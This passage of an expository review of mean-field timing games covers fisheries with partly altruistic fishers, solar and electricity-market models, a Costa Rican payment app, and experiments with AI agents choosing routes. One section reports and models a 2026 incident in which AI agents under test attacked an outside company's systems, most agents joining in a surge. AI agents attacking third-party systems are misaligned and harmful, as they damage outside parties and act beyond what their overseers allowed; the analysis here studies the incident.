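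They also warn against simple prescriptions. Germany had no comparable jump in 2011, and they suggest that the steady rate at which people imitate each other may matter more in the long run than such a jump. They leave to further research whether Italy should raise that rate or trigger another rush.

### Populations that are only partly selfish

So far we have assumed that every firm is entirely selfish. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, argue that this assumption makes standard equilibria too pessimistic about shared resources such as fish stocks. In a mean-field game, no single fisher affects the stock, so a selfish fisher has no reason to spare it and the model predicts overuse. Field studies often find otherwise. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, for example, attributed the survival of many shared resources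 to local governance and mutual restraint.

Dayanıklı and Laurière combine selfish and cooperative behaviour in two models. In the first, every fisher is partly altruistic and gives some weight to what would happen if all the others acted the same way. In the second, some fishers are entirely selfish, and the rest cooperate with one another and adjust to what the selfish ones do. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that the equilibria of both models are approximate equilibria in large finite populations.

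In Dayanıklı and Laurière's simulation, the fish stock starts at 70% of its natural maximum, and 30% is the warning level for managers. With selfish fishers the stock falls below that level, while the planner keeps it near 50%. If everyone is 30% altruistic, the stock stays above 30%. In a population split between selfish fishers and cooperators, it stays above that level when 30% of fishers are selfish but not when half are. The selfish fishers fish more, and the cooperators cut back further in response to protect the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière conclude that it is better for everyone to be somewhat altruistic than for some to be fully cooperative and the rest selfish.

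The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a particular fishery. The planner in this model considers the interests of fishers but not of people who buy fish. Because the price falls as the total catch rises, the planner limits fishing partly to keep the price up, as a cartel would. Altruism is only one possible explanation of Ostrom's cases. Local rules with penalties change selfish people's incentives, and in a small community, selfish people who can see each other may cooperate because they expect others to stop cooperating if they themselves stop.

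Which of the two kinds of population does better also depends on the game. In the price game, suppose half the firms are selfish and the others keep to the planner's date of t = 5. The selfish firms race among themselves from t = 3.59 onwards and earn 8 each, while the others earn 7, so the average is 0.5 below the planner's outcome. If fewer than half are selfish, the selfish firms earn more than 8, which is more than any firm expects under the planner's plan. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues find the same free riding in their model when part of the population abandons the plan.

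Suppose instead that every firm counts half the harm it does to those behind it. The race again starts at t = 3.59, but all the firms take part, and the average loss is 1. The divided population does better because its loyal firms stay out of the race, which leaves the selfish ones with fewer rivals. In the fishery, by contrast, the selfish fishers' extra effort cancels part of what the cooperators save.

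## How the models fare against data and experiments

### The shape of an adoption curve

Flandoli and colleagues built the late-arrival game to explain data on the solar capacity that Italian households and companies installed each year up to 2020. These two groups own about 70% of the country's solar capacity.

For households they used the imitation model, in which adoption spreads at a rate a. The best-fitting a is 0.627 until early 2012 and 0.0637 from 2014. While few households have panels, these rates mean that capacity grows by about 87% and 6.6% a year, doubling in 13 months and 11 years respectively. The model follows the household data closely in both periods.

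The first rate was fitted to only four yearly values, for 2009 to 2012, and the 2009 value is itself an estimate. To lengthen the series, Flandoli and colleagues assumed that households' share of national capacity from 2006 to 2008 was the same as in 2009, and they got the same rate to three digits. This mostly shows that national capacity grew at a similar pace, because the added points contain no separate information about households. They also fitted a separate rate to each subsidy regime, so the model describes the slowdown after 2012 without predicting it. They note that the rate may reflect lower prices and better distribution as well as imitation.

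Companies' capacity also grew exponentially before and after 2012, but around 2011 it rose steeply and almost in a straight line. Flandoli and colleagues tuned the parameters of the late-arrival game until its concave curve matched this rise. They consider the game unsuitable for the other years.

The share would also rise fastest at the start if every firm installed at a fixed rate, whatever the others did. Firms may also have had a reason to hurry that did not involve their rivals. The subsidy per kilowatt-hour fell with each new version of the scheme, from €0.36 in 2006 to €0.20 in 2012, and a firm that expected another cut would install early even if it were the only applicant. The jump is therefore consistent with a race for a limited fund, but it doesn't show that there was one. Better evidence would be that firms hurried more when they learned that others had used up part of the money.

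### Simulated electricity markets

Models of electricity markets use more data, but they use it for their inputs. *The entry and exit game in the electricity markets* (Aïd, Dumitrescu and Tankov, 2020) studies a market in which owners of possible wind farms choose when to build and owners of gas plants choose when to close. The owners affect each other only through the price of electricity. Each new wind farm lowers the price for the others (destination crowding), and each gas plant that closes raises it. Aïd and colleagues prove that the equilibrium price path is unique.

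Aïd and colleagues based their example on Britain. It starts with 35.9 gigawatts (GW) of gas plants and 35.6 GW of renewables, close to the country's 2017 capacity, and up to 47 GW of new renewables can enter. Building a wind farm costs £1,377 per kilowatt, the average from 17 studies. Wind farms produce 42.6% of their maximum output on average, based on 20 large British sites, and demand follows government projections. The running costs of gas plants come from bids in the French market, where data were easier to get. The researchers chose some other numbers ad hoc, including how quickly a plant's costs return to their average.

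Without a subsidy, nobody builds new wind farms in the simulation. With a subsidy of 27% of the building cost, renewable capacity nearly doubles in 15 years. Off-peak prices fall, especially in winter, but winter peak prices, on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., are higher than they would be without the subsidy. Wind power lowers the income of gas plants, and some of them close, so more expensive plants are needed to meet the highest demand. If the government also pays conventional plants £10 a year for each kilowatt they keep available, fewer of them close. Peak prices are then lower than they would be without any subsidy, and slightly less wind power is built. British auctions for such payments had cleared at between £8.40 and £22.50.

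These results show how a subsidy could raise peak prices, but not that British subsidies did so. Aïd and colleagues call this a "toy example" and leave realistic projections to later work. They also assume that no producer is large enough to influence the price, although they cite evidence that some did so in New York's capacity market.

Two later models make the example more realistic. Dumitrescu, Leutscher and Tankov (2022), in *Energy transition under scenario uncertainty*, add a carbon price that starts at 50 and can rise by 25 every two and a half years, up to 200. In one version, producers do not know which of two equally likely scenarios they are in. At each date the price rises with a probability of 10% in the first scenario and 90% in the second, so a single rise makes a producer 90% sure of being in the second. They find that this uncertainty significantly changes how fast renewables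 replace conventional plants, compared with a version that has only one scenario.

Bassière, Dumitrescu and Tankov (2023), in *A mean-field game model of electricity market dynamics*, include coal plants, let the model determine fuel prices and allow owners to build plants and later close them. In their 25-year simulation starting in 2018, gas replaces coal until about 2025. Renewables then replace the remaining coal and part of the gas, while some gas plants stay to meet peak demand. When plants take time to build (four years for gas, two for wind), coal plants close later and peak prices are higher in the short term. Bassière and colleagues leave detailed calibration to later work. Comparing the simulated closures and prices with actual closures and prices since 2018 would be a more direct test.

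### Measuring how much the crowd matters

A study of a payment app in Costa Rica measures the crowd's effect directly. The central bank launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money between phones, in May 2015. By 2021 more than 60% of adults used it. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, model the benefit of having the app as

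x(θ₀ + θₙN),

where N is the share of people who have it, x is how useful it is to a particular person, and θ₀ and θₙ are positive constants. Since x changes randomly over time, someone who has little use for the app this year may need it next year. Joining has a fixed cost.

Here others' adoption makes a person more willing to join, as in the late-arrival game, but it gives no reason to hurry. A person who joins early pays the cost sooner and gets only a small benefit while few others use the app. Suppose joining costs €2 a month in interest, and the app is worth €1 + €4N a month to everyone. Joining isn't worthwhile if nobody else has the app, but if everyone joins, each gets €5 a month. Both outcomes are equilibria, and identical people would move from one to the other in a single jump. In Alvarez and colleagues' model, adoption is gradual because x varies and people wait until it is high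 enough. If too few people have the app at the start, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody else ever joins.

To look for this effect, Alvarez and colleagues combined records of every transaction on the app with records of each person's relatives, neighbours and employer. About 72% of transactions in 2018 were between people connected in at least one of these ways. As the model predicts, people who joined when few of their neighbours had the app used it more than those who joined later. The early users also had higher wages on average.

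People use the app more as it spreads among those they know, but this doesn't show that others' adoption is the cause. Friends may share tastes, or a new shop may affect a whole neighbourhood. Alvarez and colleagues therefore followed workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and moved to workplaces where a larger or smaller share of their co-workers used the app. Among workers who already had the app, use changed with that share, which can't be explained by their learning that the app existed. However, a layoff doesn't determine where someone works next, so the result may still partly reflect people choosing their co-workers.

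In the model fitted to these data, the best subsidy leads everyone to adopt. A person who joins makes the app more useful to its other users but ignores that benefit, and the subsidy corrects for this. The result depends on the estimated strength of the crowd's effect. To match the slow start of adoption, Alvarez and colleagues also had to assume that news of the app spread gradually, so waiting for others does not explain all of the delay.

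### A surge without mutual influence

In Costa Rica, people influenced one another and adoption was slow. In a case from July 2026, by contrast, there was a sudden surge that mutual influence does not seem to explain. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, fitted a stopping game to the published record, which gives times for 1,206 agents that were in contact with one another. Of these, 684 joined the attack.

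In Graber's game, each agent has a limited time left and decides when, if ever, to join the attack. Its choice depends on how it believes the test would be scored. In the base model, joining is a strategic substitute. Anything useful that the attackers find helps all the agents, so each additional attacker makes waiting more attractive. This is unlike a bank run, although many agents joined within a day, which looks like one. For each of 4,236 combinations of parameters, Graber solved the game starting from nobody attacking and again from everyone attacking, and both starts led to the same equilibrium.

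Graber set six targets in advance and gave the model the agents' actual arrival and departure times.

| Feature | Record | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever joined | 57% | 54% |
| Share attacking during the 32 hours before the surge | steady at 22% | no steady period |
| Time when half of those present were attacking | 11 July, 09:30 UTC | within 3 hours |
| Share attacking after the surge | 92% | at most 77% |
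| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 |
| Median time left on arrival, attackers and others | 26 and 7 hours | 18 and 14 hours |

The base model reproduces the total and the timing of the surge but little else. Its typical error in the share that had joined by each hour is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for a simple S-shaped curve with three parameters and no theory of behaviour.

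Graber then tried versions in which the attackers' own activity produced the discoveries that made joining more worthwhile. These failed because agents that expect a discovery wait for it, so the increase in what agents could do came a median of 20 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. Graber got a much better fit by taking the times of six public discoveries from the record and letting the agents' beliefs differ. Each discovery lowers how confident an agent must be for joining to be worthwhile. Suppose that at first only agents at least 80% confident in the belief join, and that they make up 22% of the total. The share stays at 22% until a discovery lowers the threshold to 50%, which brings in everyone between 50% and 80% confident, even if no agent cares what the others do.

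This version has an error of 2.0 points, less than half that of the S-shaped curve. In another version, agents do not know when the discoveries will come and do not influence one another. It meets five of the six targets and narrowly misses the high share attacking after the surge. Graber concludes that public news, reaching agents with different beliefs, explains the timing better than mutual influence does.

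Graber's explanation was fitted to one incident after the fact. The model takes the discoveries as given, and Graber attributes them to a small group of agents that a mean-field game cannot describe. Two of the six discoveries came while the share was steady at 22% and did not change it. Graber chose the spread of beliefs to fit the record, which does not measure that spread. The record also doesn't show which agents received instructions from others, so it cannot rule out direct influence among those who responded.

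The same caution applies to the Italian companies. If a surge can come from public news alone, the 2011 jump could be a common response to the new subsidy.

### Do players find the equilibrium?

In an experiment, the researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they know what the equilibrium is. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked AI agents and people to choose between two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip takes

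20 + 80n/N minutes.

In equilibrium, half the players take each road and everyone travels for 60 minutes. The experiment tests repeated route choice, not the choice of a single date for switching. Players choose again in every round and can always go back, so nobody can gain by being early. Like the switching games, the experiment involves destination crowding and requires similar players to divide between two options.

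The main test used groups of 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Each group played 60 rounds, and Ezaki and colleagues ran ten groups under each of four conditions. In the condition with no traffic report, agents knew only their own recent trips. Almost all of them changed roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. In one group, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 then switched while 19 of the 21 stayed, which made the next split 2 to 48. Here the loop of guesses and responses overshoots, with yesterday's traffic as the guess.

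A report of the previous day's travel times reduced the average trip to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, only 7% changed roads in a typical round, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, and when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds, none of the ten groups escaped this pattern. The warning led the agents to expect others to move to the less crowded road, so they stayed where they were.

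In twelve groups of 20 people, half saw the travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Trips averaged 62 minutes under both conditions, about the same as if all 20 people had chosen by tossing a coin. Under the warning, people changed roads after 47% of slow trips and 43% of fast ones. AI agents in groups of the same size changed after 3% of slow trips and 100% of fast ones, so the few who reached the empty road switched back on the next trip. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout. Such differences can divide a population without anyone randomising, as Anderson and colleagues suggest for timing games, but the experiment doesn't prove that they kept the roads balanced.

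Mixing instructions also helped the agents. In groups of 20, the average was 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the rest got only travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did.

In another 24 groups of 20, people and AI agents shared the roads, and all received the tip and the warning. For comparison, the table also includes the groups made up only of people or only of agents.

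| AI agents among the 20 players | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 91% |
| 20 | – | 96 | – |

People increasingly used the road that the agents avoided, which lowered the group's average trip time but left the agents with the longer trips. People could have done this without understanding the agents. They tended to stay on a road after a fast trip and leave it after a slow one, and they were poor at guessing how many players were AI agents.

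The strength of the effect depends on the AI model. The warning also lengthened trips for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes respectively, and neither locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini stopped locking onto one road when it could reason before answering, but its trips were still longer with the warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even when it got the tip without the warning.

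Several features of the design limit these results. The instructions told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another. Ezaki and colleagues ran the human and all-agent groups at different times and with different incentives. In the mixed groups, the number of agents was related to the order of recruitment, and they completed some of these groups under rules they had amended after seeing early results. They did not test populations that combine different AI models, which would show whether the agents fail to divide because they are all alike.
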